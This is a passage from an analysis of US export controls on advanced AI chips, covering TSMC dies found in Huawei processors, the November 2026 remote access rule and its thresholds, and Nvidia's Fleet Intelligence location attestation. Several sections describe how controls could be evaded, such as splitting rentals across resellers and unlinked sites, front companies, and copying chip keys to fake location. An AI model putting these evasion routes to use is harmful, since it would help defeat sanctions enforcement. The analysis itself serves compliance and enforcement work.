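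BIS justified the listing partly by citing a "risk of diversion to Huawei", which is weaker than a finding that Sophgo had diverted the dies. The notice also shows how hard it can be to screen customers by name, since one company appears as Wuhan Sophgo in one paragraph and as Wuhan Suanneng in the next.

Two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, according to Claims Journal. The rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the unlawful transactions, so a $1 billion fine would require at least $500 million in sales. That is about $170 per die on Heim's estimate of the number of dies, or $250 if there were two million. BIS does not always ask for the maximum. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for shipping more than $1.1 billion of disk drives to Huawei.

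The Commerce Department had taken no public action against TSMC by that date. TSMC said it was cooperating and repeated that it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. That could be true even if millions of TSMC's dies ended up in Huawei's products, because it would have sold them to Sophgo.

### The January 2025 presumption

BIS concluded that foundries could not rely on what customers told them about a chip's performance. Under the rule it issued in January 2025, a foundry or packager must presume that a logic chip is a controlled data centre chip if the foundry used a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or a transistor design that is not flat. A foundry always knows which process it used. There were three ways to overcome the presumption:

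- **A trusted designer.** BIS approved 33 companies at the start, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. It also recognised "authorised" designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, if they had no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. The foundry must vet authorised designers and report their orders to BIS every quarter.
- **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip outside China and the other restricted countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
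- **Packaging by an approved company.** The packager makes the same attestation. The first list had 24 companies, including TSMC itself.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, a single die reaches 30 billion at about 18 by 18 millimetres.

These checks would probably have stopped the Sophgo order if they had existed earlier. Sophgo is Chinese, so it could not have become an approved or authorised designer, and a large AI die would have exceeded the transistor limit. TSMC would have had to apply for a licence even if it did not know that Huawei was involved.

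The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) originally planned to tighten the conditions for authorised designers in April 2026, but its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31. After that, a designer must have applied for approved status to be authorised, and it can remain authorised for only 180 days while it waits for a decision.

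### The November 2026 changes

Chinese designers could still order smaller advanced chips if the packager attested to the transistor count. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until November 2026, although Reuters could not verify the arrangements.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about rented computing, closed this route for many designers when it took effect on November 19. According to the National Law Review (2026), foundries and packagers must check both where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. An attestation about transistors is no longer enough if either location is in China, another country on certain US control lists, or one of the five countries, including Thailand and Malaysia, that became subject to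 licensing that month.

| Designer | From January 2025 | From November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, such as Nvidia | Overcomes the presumption | No change |
| Authorised, such as an eligible Taiwanese firm | Overcomes the presumption | No change |
| Chinese, or with a Chinese ultimate parent | Packager can attest to a low transistor count | Needs a licence unless an exception applies |
| Israeli, without approved status | Packager can attest to a low transistor count | Needs approved status or a licence |

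The Israeli example comes from Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), which warns of immediate disruption for such designers because they cannot become authorised.

TSMC responded by halting affected orders at 16 nanometres and below from customers without a US licence, according to two people cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Its guidance generally limits affected Chinese designers to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Staff must also examine a customer's major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, even when the order comes through a subsidiary in Europe or Japan. TSMC confirmed only that it would comply with the new rule.

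The checks also affect companies unrelated to AI, because phones, televisions and cars use chips made with these processes. TSMC has also paused some orders from non-Chinese designers, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*.

A front company could still try to pass the new test by hiding its Chinese owner, as some suspect Megaspeed of doing. It would have to pose as a designer in an eligible country, and the foundry would have to vet it and report its orders to BIS. The vetting and reports would give investigators more records to compare, but they would still have to find out who owned the company.

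### One sample and a large stockpile

TechInsights found the TSMC die in a card it had bought, and other 910Bs could have SMIC dies. To find out which dies a particular cluster contains, an inspector would have to take apart a random sample of its processors. If all the processors in a sample of 20 had TSMC dies, up to 14% of those in the cluster could still have SMIC dies, at 95% confidence. The analysis would also destroy the 20 processors.

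The date on a package can also mislead an assessor, because it may be the date of assembly, and the die inside could be years older. Particle News cites a Huawei plan to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Each contains two computing dies, so a stockpile of three million dies would last two and a half years at that rate, and two million would last 20 months. Huawei has already used some of the dies, and others will have been defective, but it could keep selling processors with TSMC silicon long after the supply stopped.

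A TSMC die in a new 910C is therefore not evidence that TSMC is still supplying Huawei, and it is little help in estimating how many dies SMIC can make. An estimate of China's manufacturing capacity that counted every Ascend chip as Chinese-made would be too high, because some contain TSMC dies.

A teardown of the Ascend 950, which DeepSeek reportedly plans to use for V5, could reveal more about current production. The chip is a newer design, so Huawei could not take its computing dies from those that Sophgo ordered.

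## Rented chips in Southeast Asia and the US remote access rule

An assessor can use serial numbers and teardowns to establish what a chip is and where it came from, but not who is using it over a network. When a Chinese company rents chips in Southeast Asia, the assessor has to identify the company from contracts, customer files and bills. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires chip suppliers and data centre operators to collect much of this information.

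### How a developer trains on someone else's chips

The developer, or tenant, signs a contract for a number of servers, and the operator gives its engineers accounts on the cluster. They upload their code and training data, start the run and monitor it from their own offices. When it ends, they download the weights, and the developer can then run the model anywhere. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, for example, take up about 671 gigabytes when stored at 8 bits each, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

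Several companies may come between the data centre's owner and the tenant. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed for this in its programme for approving data centres, which it has since abolished. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the department recognised that different parties may own the data centre, guard it, own the hardware, control the logins and use the computing power. The table shows what each company in a typical chain is likely to know.

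| Party | What it provides | What it is likely to know about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Building, power and cooling | Who leases the hall and how much electricity it uses |
| Hardware owner | Servers | Who operates the servers and who pays for them |
| Cloud operator | A working cluster and user accounts | Its direct customer, the hours used, login addresses |
| Reseller | Capacity it has bought in bulk | The tenant's name, payment details and stated purpose |
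| Tenant | Code and training data | What it is training, and for whom |

One company often fills two or three of these roles. If there is a reseller, the operator can see how heavily the chips are used but may not know the tenant's name, while the reseller knows the name but may never see the machines. Login addresses are weak evidence of where a user is, because someone in Shanghai can connect through a computer in Singapore. The tenant may also be training the model for someone else.

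In November 2025 the Financial Times, citing people with direct knowledge, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and operated. The sources did not identify a particular cluster, so outsiders could not check the account against a site's power or a server maker's deliveries.

Two Wall Street Journal reports each describe one arrangement. According to the first, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. They planned to train a model on about 300 servers with Nvidia chips that their employer had rented there, then take it home. Carrying the drives avoided a long upload that a network operator might have noticed. The employer first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, then, at the data centre's request, through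 a new Malaysian company with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. An operator that checked only where its customer was registered would have recorded the customer as Malaysian.

The second report, from November 2025, concerns about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Aivres, the Californian server maker whose parent company is partly owned by Inspur, sold the servers to the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. Indosat had already found a customer, the Shanghai startup INF Tech. The newspaper could name the server maker, the owner and the tenant, which is rare. The chips never had to enter China, and the arrangement appeared to be lawful at the time.

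Such rentals may be common, since Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to S&P Global. But some of that capacity probably holds hardware other than advanced Nvidia chips, because Chinese-owned companies have needed a US licence to install those chips in leased halls since late 2023.

### The 12 million TPP threshold

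BIS (2026) announced the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting around its chip controls through data centres in third countries. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until January 19, 2027. The original text uses "super intelligence" where most people would write "artificial intelligence", because an executive order requires it.

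The main provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre outside the United States if it knows the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by not asking.

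An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre therefore exceeds the limit with its 758th H100. It would also exceed it with 95 eight-chip H100 servers, 334 B200s or five racks of 72 B200s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, calls the threshold notably low. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, would have let a customer buy more than twice that amount each year without a licence.

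Both arrangements The Wall Street Journal described would be well above the threshold. If the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight H100s each, they would have had about 38 million TPP, or three times the threshold. The 2,300 Blackwells, at 36,000 TPP per chip, would have about 83 million, almost seven times the threshold.

A tenant that stayed below the threshold could still do a training run like the one that made DeepSeek famous. With 757 H100s running as fast as DeepSeek's chips did, pre-training V3 would take 147 days. Pre-training V4-Pro would take about 14 months, which is probably too long for a company that has to keep up with its competitors, so the threshold should prevent the largest training runs.

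TPP also measures speed rather than work done. A restricted company that used 1,000 H100s for one day would exceed the threshold despite using only 24,000 chip-hours, while one that used 700 for a year would stay under it despite using more than six million. An assessor estimating how much training a tenant could have done needs to know the length of the rental as well as the number of chips.

Satellite images are useless for monitoring a limit this small. By SpaceX's power figures, 758 H100s need only about 1.1 megawatts of IT power, so they could fit in one room of a large building. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts.

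### Linked data centres

The rule adds up the computing power across "linked data centers" because an operator could put 700 H100s in each of three buildings and let one tenant use them all. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that these are facilities whose physical or digital network connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. The buildings do not have to be close together or connected by a private cable.

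Nearly all data centres have an internet connection, so an assessor would need to establish whether the sites work as one system, which depends on how the operator schedules jobs. Two buildings are probably linked if a tenant can submit one job and the software may run it in either. If the tenant has a separate account and separate storage in each building, the evidence for a link is weaker. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing for restricted customers apart from the rest. This separation would also make the operators' totals easier to check.

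### Chips that are already installed

Under section 744.24, a data centre that bought its chips lawfully may need a licence years later because it has taken on a new customer, whereas older export controls mostly applied at shipment. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the hardware has not moved. The duty falls on whoever has the chips, including an operator that bought them second-hand.

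Suppliers that ship without a licence must now tell the recipient about this duty in writing. In a later investigation, the notice could help show that an operator that received it knew the rule.

A data centre that already served restricted companies on a significant scale before the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue doing so. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant" here, although BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. An operator without a licence will "face future export restrictions", but WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition that a licence would lift.

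BIS reviews the applications case by case, so the rule does not ban renting to Chinese companies. The applications should also give BIS a list of the larger tenants in the region. Operators that do not want to be on the list have until February to end their contracts.

### What operators and suppliers must ask their customers

Before November 2026, a chip supplier did not have to check beyond the data centre. Now it must obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, and be able to give that information to BIS. The data centre's checks must cover direct and indirect ownership, to catch restricted companies that rent through subsidiaries or spin-offs. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must presume a prohibited use until it has resolved the doubt.

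The checks also extend to the tenant's customers. The preamble covers a tenant from, say, Japan that is training a model for a Chinese company, taking part in the training or providing models to that company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's lawyers warn that existing contracts may not give operators the information they need about a tenant's customers, so some may need amending.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends that operators find out who ultimately owns each customer, obtain statements about what the computing power is for, and forbid resale to restricted companies. It says contracts should let operators audit customers and cut off their access. It also advises operators to keep a running total of the computing power each group of related customers receives across linked sites.

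Most of these checks begin with what the customer says about itself. The engineers' employer in Malaysia could have shown an operator a genuine registration certificate and three real directors. To find the owner, the operator would have needed the offshore parent's register, if that was public, or the name on the bank account that paid the rent. Prepayments are often especially informative, as Apex's deposits with Megaspeed were, because few companies pay in advance for another company's training run.

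An operator also has its own evidence about a customer. Its staff know who calls when a job fails, in what language and at what hours, and its records contain the addresses the customer logs in from. Each clue is weak by itself, but together they could show that a Malaysian startup has an engineering team in Hangzhou.

### The exclusion for recommender systems

Online shops and social networks use AI chips to decide which products or videos to show each user. The rule exempts computing power for these "commercial recommender systems" because, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), they do not pose the same threat to national security. The systems may only rank, filter or suggest things that already exist, so one that writes text or makes images does not qualify. A supplier that relies on the exemption must report the customer, the amount of computing power and its own checks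 to BIS.

This will be difficult to verify because ByteDance needs recommender systems for its video apps and also trains language models, and it can use the same H100s for both. An inspector who visited a cluster during the day would not learn what ran on it at night. The operator's job logs would help, but the tenant chooses the names of the jobs, so the inspector might have to examine the software or the files it produces.

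Operators also cannot yet be sure what they are allowed to do. Katten finds that the preamble gives operators serving recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence, which contradicts the exclusion in the rule itself.

### Licences for five countries and the monthly reports

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Holland & Knight says that chips sent to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, with an exception for certain approved companies.

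Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent do not need the country licence, as long as the supplier reports each transaction to BIS under section 743.10. They are still subject to the 12 million TPP limit, so an American cloud company in Johor cannot freely rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer. The reports are due on the first business day of the following month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what they must contain:

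- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the detailed export-control classification
- the product name and stock code
- the TPP
- the quantity
- the date of the transaction

If BIS had received such reports for every buyer, it could have compared Megaspeed's purchases with the number of chips on site without waiting for Nvidia's figures. But the reports cover only buyers with American owners, which are probably the least likely to divert chips. BIS must rely on licence applications for all other buyers, and a company may apply for more chips than it receives. The list also omits serial numbers, so an inspector could use the reports to check how many B200s a building should contain, but not whether those in the racks are the ones the supplier sent.

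The table shows which tracing question each provision helps to answer and who has the evidence.

| Provision | Question | Who has the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million TPP threshold | How much computing power do restricted companies use here? | Operator |
| Customer checks | Who is the tenant, and who owns it? | Operator and reseller, with information for the supplier |
| Change of use | Has the user changed since delivery? | Operator, and BIS if the operator applies for a licence |
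| Recommender exclusion | What is the computing power for? | Tenant and operator, with a report to BIS |
| Five-country licences | Who will receive the chips, and where? | BIS |
| Monthly reports | What did American-owned recipients receive? | BIS |

None of these provisions connects a given number of chip-hours to a model. They also do not apply to chips in the United States, because section 744.24 concerns exports and transfers abroad. The rule would therefore not stop a Chinese company from renting 1,000 H100s in Virginia, although the company would need a licence to rent the same number in Malaysia.

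### A tenant split among several resellers

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to rent 3,000 H100s, which have a total TPP of 47.5 million. It sets up five companies in different countries, and each rents 600 H100s from a different reseller. Each contract covers 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold.

If all five resellers buy their capacity from the same data centre, the arrangement needs a licence, because the rule counts indirect access and all the computing power at one site. The operator's files list five resellers from five countries, so it will discover the tenants' common owner only if each reseller passes on its tenant's ownership papers and someone compares them. If a reseller refuses, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before it ships more chips. Katten names opaque resellers as an arrangement that can trigger the licence requirement.

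If the resellers use five separate data centres with different operators, the result depends on whether the sites are linked. A developer that wants to train one large model on all 3,000 chips has to connect the sites, and they might then count as linked even though none of the operators knows about the others. Training across them would also be slow. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every step. For a model the size of V3, with 2 bytes per parameter, that means exchanging roughly 1.3 terabytes. Over a line that carries 100 gigabits a second, one exchange would take almost two minutes, and a long run needs a great many of them. Some training methods exchange results much less often, but an assessor could still look for regular bursts of traffic between supposedly unrelated customers.

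The developer could avoid this by giving each site its own job. It might test five designs at once, or train the model at home and use the rented chips to generate answers for reinforcement learning. The sites would then not need to communicate, and no operator would see more than 9.5 million TPP. As the law firms describe it, the rule has no provision for adding up a tenant's computing power across unlinked data centres. This arrangement may therefore be lawful, unless the older control described below applies.

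Only someone with files from all five operators could find the connection. The most useful details to compare would be each tenant's ultimate parent company, the bank account used to pay the rent, and any engineers or login keys that appear at more than one site. BIS can ask suppliers for the information they have collected, but the rule does not create a common record of tenants that BIS could search for matches.

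It is similarly unclear whether computing power rented by unrelated customers should be added together. If ten Chinese companies each rent 200 H100s at the same site, they have 31.7 million TPP together but only 3.2 million each. WilmerHale describes the threshold as applying to what restricted companies receive at a data centre, which suggests using the combined total. Katten advises counting by group of related customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's lawyers think the rule does not settle the matter. An assessor should calculate both totals until BIS explains which one counts.

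### Whether rental was already illegal

BIS maintains that some rentals have needed a licence since 2023. A control from that year, in section 744.23, covers advanced chips that go to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. The regulations give the example of a Chinese cloud company with operations abroad. In the new rule, BIS interprets "for an entity" to include chips that somebody else buys and operates, if a restricted company is the exclusive or primary remote user. A primary user is one that uses more than 50% of the total computing power.

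This test and the 12 million TPP threshold cover different arrangements. A data centre that rents all 500 of its H100s to one Chinese company is below the threshold but fails the 50% test. One that rents 2,000 of its 20,000 H100s to the same company passes the 50% test, but the rented chips total 31.7 million TPP, well above the threshold.

Operators can reasonably object that BIS had told them something else. It had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) summarises a policy that BIS published in May 2025 on cloud companies that train models for Chinese customers. BIS treated such training as a warning sign of possible military or weapons uses, which would have been odd if it had thought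 the large rentals were already illegal for any purpose. As late as January 2026, Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) stated that BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports.

In the first half of 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the older control applied to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* dates the control to November 2023. But according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS also told genuine data centre operators in the guidance that they did not have to stop using their chips because of it.

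Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", which seems fair. The claims are most convincing where an operator bought chips specifically for one Chinese customer, as Indosat reportedly did for INF Tech, because those chips can naturally be described as being for that customer. They are much less convincing where an operator bought chips for the general market and found a year later that Chinese tenants were using 55% of them.

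BIS wants companies that broke the older control to report themselves. If many do, it could learn which companies rented which chips over three years. But a company that believes it acted lawfully has little reason to report itself, and Katten advises companies to speak to a lawyer first. Until a court decides the question, an assessor should call a large rental from before November 2026 disputed rather than illegal.

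### Whether BIS may regulate a service

The legal basis for the new control is also uncertain. BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods, software and technology that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The law does not explicitly mention remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

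BIS can answer that it is regulating chips, which the law covers. It has long restricted shipments based on what the buyer will do with the goods, and selling to a data centre that serves a military user is a familiar kind of prohibited sale. This argument works well for new shipments, but it is harder to make for chips that have been in the same rack since 2024 if the only change is that the operator has created an account for another customer. BIS has to argue that the new account changes the chips' end use or end user. An operator would reply that it is still the end user and is selling a service.

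The House of Representatives passed a bill that would end the argument, the Remote Access Security Act, on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill would let the government control remote access to American goods, software and technology whose use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS could license remote access and punish violations. Latham & Watkins (2026) describe the bill as covering items in the United States, which section 744.24 leaves out.

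Two Republicans, McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, introduced the *Remote Access Security Act* in the U.S. Senate on December 17, 2025, and it went to the Banking Committee. It had not become law by November 18, 2026, and it will lapse if the Senate has not passed it when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The bill weakens BIS's position in one respect. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently believing that it needed the additional power. A company that challenges the rule in court will mention this. It could also point out that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over the rule.

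### Is rental easier to supervise than ownership?

Some of the disagreement is about policy rather than law. A government that forbids rental may push Chinese developers towards smuggled chips, which are much harder to supervise. Rented chips stay in a known building, where the operator records how many the tenant uses and for how long. If the tenant turns out to work for the military, the operator can cut off its access the same day, which nobody can do when a developer runs smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia.

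This argument depends on somebody using the opportunity. In the Malaysian case, the data centre allegedly suggested that its customer rent through a local company, which made the customer harder to identify. An operator earns money from its tenants and may prefer not to know much about them. Closing an account also comes too late if the tenant has already downloaded the model. The new rule also removes the AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting the weights of advanced models.

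Case-by-case licensing could preserve some of the advantages of rental. BIS could approve a tenant on the condition that the operator keeps the tenant's job logs and reports any increase in use. But if BIS rejects nearly every application, the larger Chinese tenants will leave or hide, and BIS will lose the information their applications would have provided.

### China, Singapore and Malaysia

Most of the records are in countries where BIS has no authority to search for them. China opposes US chip controls, so its authorities are unlikely to help an operator in Johor find out who owns a tenant. Singapore said in 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but that it would not tolerate companies that used Singapore to evade them. Its fraud case over the server sales follows this approach, because lying to a supplier is a crime under Singapore's own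 law, regardless of US rules.

Malaysia has gone further in regulating the chips themselves. After the report about the suitcases of hard drives, its trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or transship advanced American AI chips. The permit rule helps against diversion but does not affect a tenant who leaves the chips in Johor and takes home only the model.

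In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The two figures would be most useful together, because officials could check whether a site was drawing enough power for the chips it had imported. A site with 10,000 H100s should need about 15 megawatts of IT power when it is busy. If it never used more than eight megawatts, officials could ask to see the rest of the chips. This comparison would have caught a buyer like OBON, which allegedly lacked the electricity for its servers, without officials having to rely on a lease or a label. They would also need the operators' customer files to learn who was using the chips.

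Malaysia and Singapore have a strong reason to cooperate, because the US Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and has threatened them with import restrictions and stricter licensing. It could also put companies involved in evasion on the Entity List.

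## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act: proving where a chip is

The remote access rule limits what a data centre may rent to restricted companies, but the limit has little effect if the chips are no longer there. In the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, inspectors had to visit warehouses to check for the chips, and in the Supermicro case they allegedly counted dummies. If officials could verify the chips' identity and location over a network, they could check them every day. Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it would require some foreign customers to install software for this purpose. Congress is also close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make some form of checking compulsory for most advanced AI chips sent abroad.

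### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence is a monitoring service for data centres that use Nvidia's chips. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia's technical description, the agent records each chip's power use, temperature, memory errors, driver and firmware versions, and how busy it is, then sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The operator sees the results on a dashboard, grouped by the location where it enrolled the servers. The agent cannot change any settings, and Nvidia publishes its source code so that customers can check what it sends.

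An honest operator could produce a good inventory from these readings, but a dishonest one could invent them. Fleet Intelligence therefore also offers attestation, a cryptographically signed statement from the chip about its identity or state. Attestation relies on a pair of keys. The chip keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check has four steps:

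1. The agent asks the running chip for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The chip signs the measurements, using a certificate that traces back to Nvidia.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service.
4. The service compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

The service repeats this check daily, or whenever the operator asks. A pass is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia chip with unaltered firmware is running, since an empty case with a copied label would fail, but it does not show where the chip is. Nvidia's technical description does not explain how the service locates a chip, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it combines the agent's readings with communication delays.

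The agent supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but attestation works only on the last two. This gap is serious because much of the alleged smuggling involves H100s and H200s, which are Hopper chips. For these chips, an auditor using Fleet Intelligence would have only unsigned readings from a server that the suspected smuggler controls.

### From an optional service to a requirement

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional tool for finding faulty chips and saving power, and did not mention smuggling. It added that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches (which would let someone disable a chip remotely) or backdoors (hidden ways into a system). Journalists immediately saw that the software could also help combat smuggling, as the title of Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling*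 (2025) shows. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), Nvidia published its technical description in May 2026. Nvidia offers the service free of charge.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The announcement came a day before Jensen Huang was due to meet three House committees in private (The Business Times, *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*). Bloomberg saw the wider compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

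Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. That is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. For a comparison with the world's stock, an assessor can use Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up 3% of all AI computing capacity at the end of 2025:

660,000 ÷ 0.03 = 22 million H100-equivalents

If all 100,000 GPUs were B200s, they would equal 230,000 H100s, or about 1% of that total. If all were H100s, they would be less than half a percent. The total includes chips from Google, Huawei and others, so the share of Nvidia's own chips would be somewhat higher, but the world has added a great deal of capacity since 2025, which lowers the share. Nvidia has not said how many of the 100,000 are outside the United States, or how many are Hopper chips that cannot sign anything.

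Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia has also not given a start date, listed the chip generations or said what happens to operators that decline. Nor has Nvidia said whether BIS will receive data outside audits. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* finds no mention of penalties. It is unclear whether the requirement applies to chips that customers already own, or to a telecoms company such as Indosat, which rents out chips but is not mainly a neocloud.

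The penalty matters because Nvidia's obvious threat, to stop selling to an operator, did not work well with Megaspeed, which kept receiving hardware for months after Nvidia had blocked it. For the threat to work, server makers and distributors would have to stop selling to the operator too.

Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if this helped customers get approval for their GPUs. But he feared the new US rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

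### How a delay limits the distance

Location verification by delay relies on the fact that a signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the sender is nearby. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

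Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. The signal has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

For a reply that takes 10 milliseconds:

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign. An assessor should not subtract a guess for these delays, since a smuggler might have a faster connection than the assessor assumed. A cautious assessor would also allow for a radio link, whose signals travel at nearly 300,000 km per second, which raises the limit to 1,500 km.

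The table shows how quickly a chip would have to reply to prove that it was not in mainland China or on Hainan, for landmarks in three cities. The distances are approximate.

| Landmark | Nearest Chinese territory | Distance | Limit for fibre | Limit for radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Bangkok | Yunnan | 830 km | 8.3 ms | 5.5 ms |
| Hanoi | Guangxi | 140 km | 1.4 ms | 0.9 ms |

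The method suits Johor particularly well. A chip there is a few dozen kilometres from a landmark in Singapore and could easily reply within 10 milliseconds, which a chip in China could not do over any kind of link. In northern Vietnam, which borders China, the method would need a much faster reply, and a chip that took two milliseconds to sign its reply would fail even in the same building as the landmark.

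A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. Suppose a chip takes 60 milliseconds to answer the landmark in Singapore. A signal needs at least 38 milliseconds to travel over fibre to Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, and back, so the chip could be there. It could also be in Johor on a congested network, or its operator could be delaying the reply on purpose. An official should treat a slow reply as a reason to test again or visit, not as evidence of smuggling.

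With several landmarks, the assessor can draw a circle around each and look for where the circles overlap. An operator that delays its replies only makes the circles larger.

### Landmark servers and the chip's key

The accuracy depends on how close the landmarks are and how fast the connection is. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates it at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News, which relies on a report by Tech Times. A signal travels that distance and back in only 0.3 milliseconds, so even a small delay in the chip or the network spoils the measurement. The test can show that a chip is in the right country, but usually not that it is in the right building. It would probably not reveal that an operator had moved its servers between two data centres in Johor.

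The assessor also has to trust the landmark servers. A delay shows the maximum distance between the chip and a server, so if the server is not where its owner claims, the circle drawn around it is in the wrong place. A landmark owned by the data centre's operator would be poor evidence. Governments could place landmarks in embassies, or pay several unrelated network companies to host them and compare the results.

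The chip's private key is just as important. Suppose a smuggler leaves an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shanghai. Without the key, the computer cannot sign the random number and has to forward it to Shanghai, and the extra distance delays the reply. If the smuggler copies the key out of the chip, the computer can answer immediately. Voltgrid News notes that someone with enough resources could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. If each chip has its own key and the hardware protects it well, the smuggler has to repeat the work for every chip, but a flaw that exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips would be far more damaging.

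Fleet Intelligence does not offer attestation for Hopper chips, so for those chips a quick reply shows only that some computer is near the landmark. Adding more landmarks would not help.

### IP addresses, satellite positioning and visits

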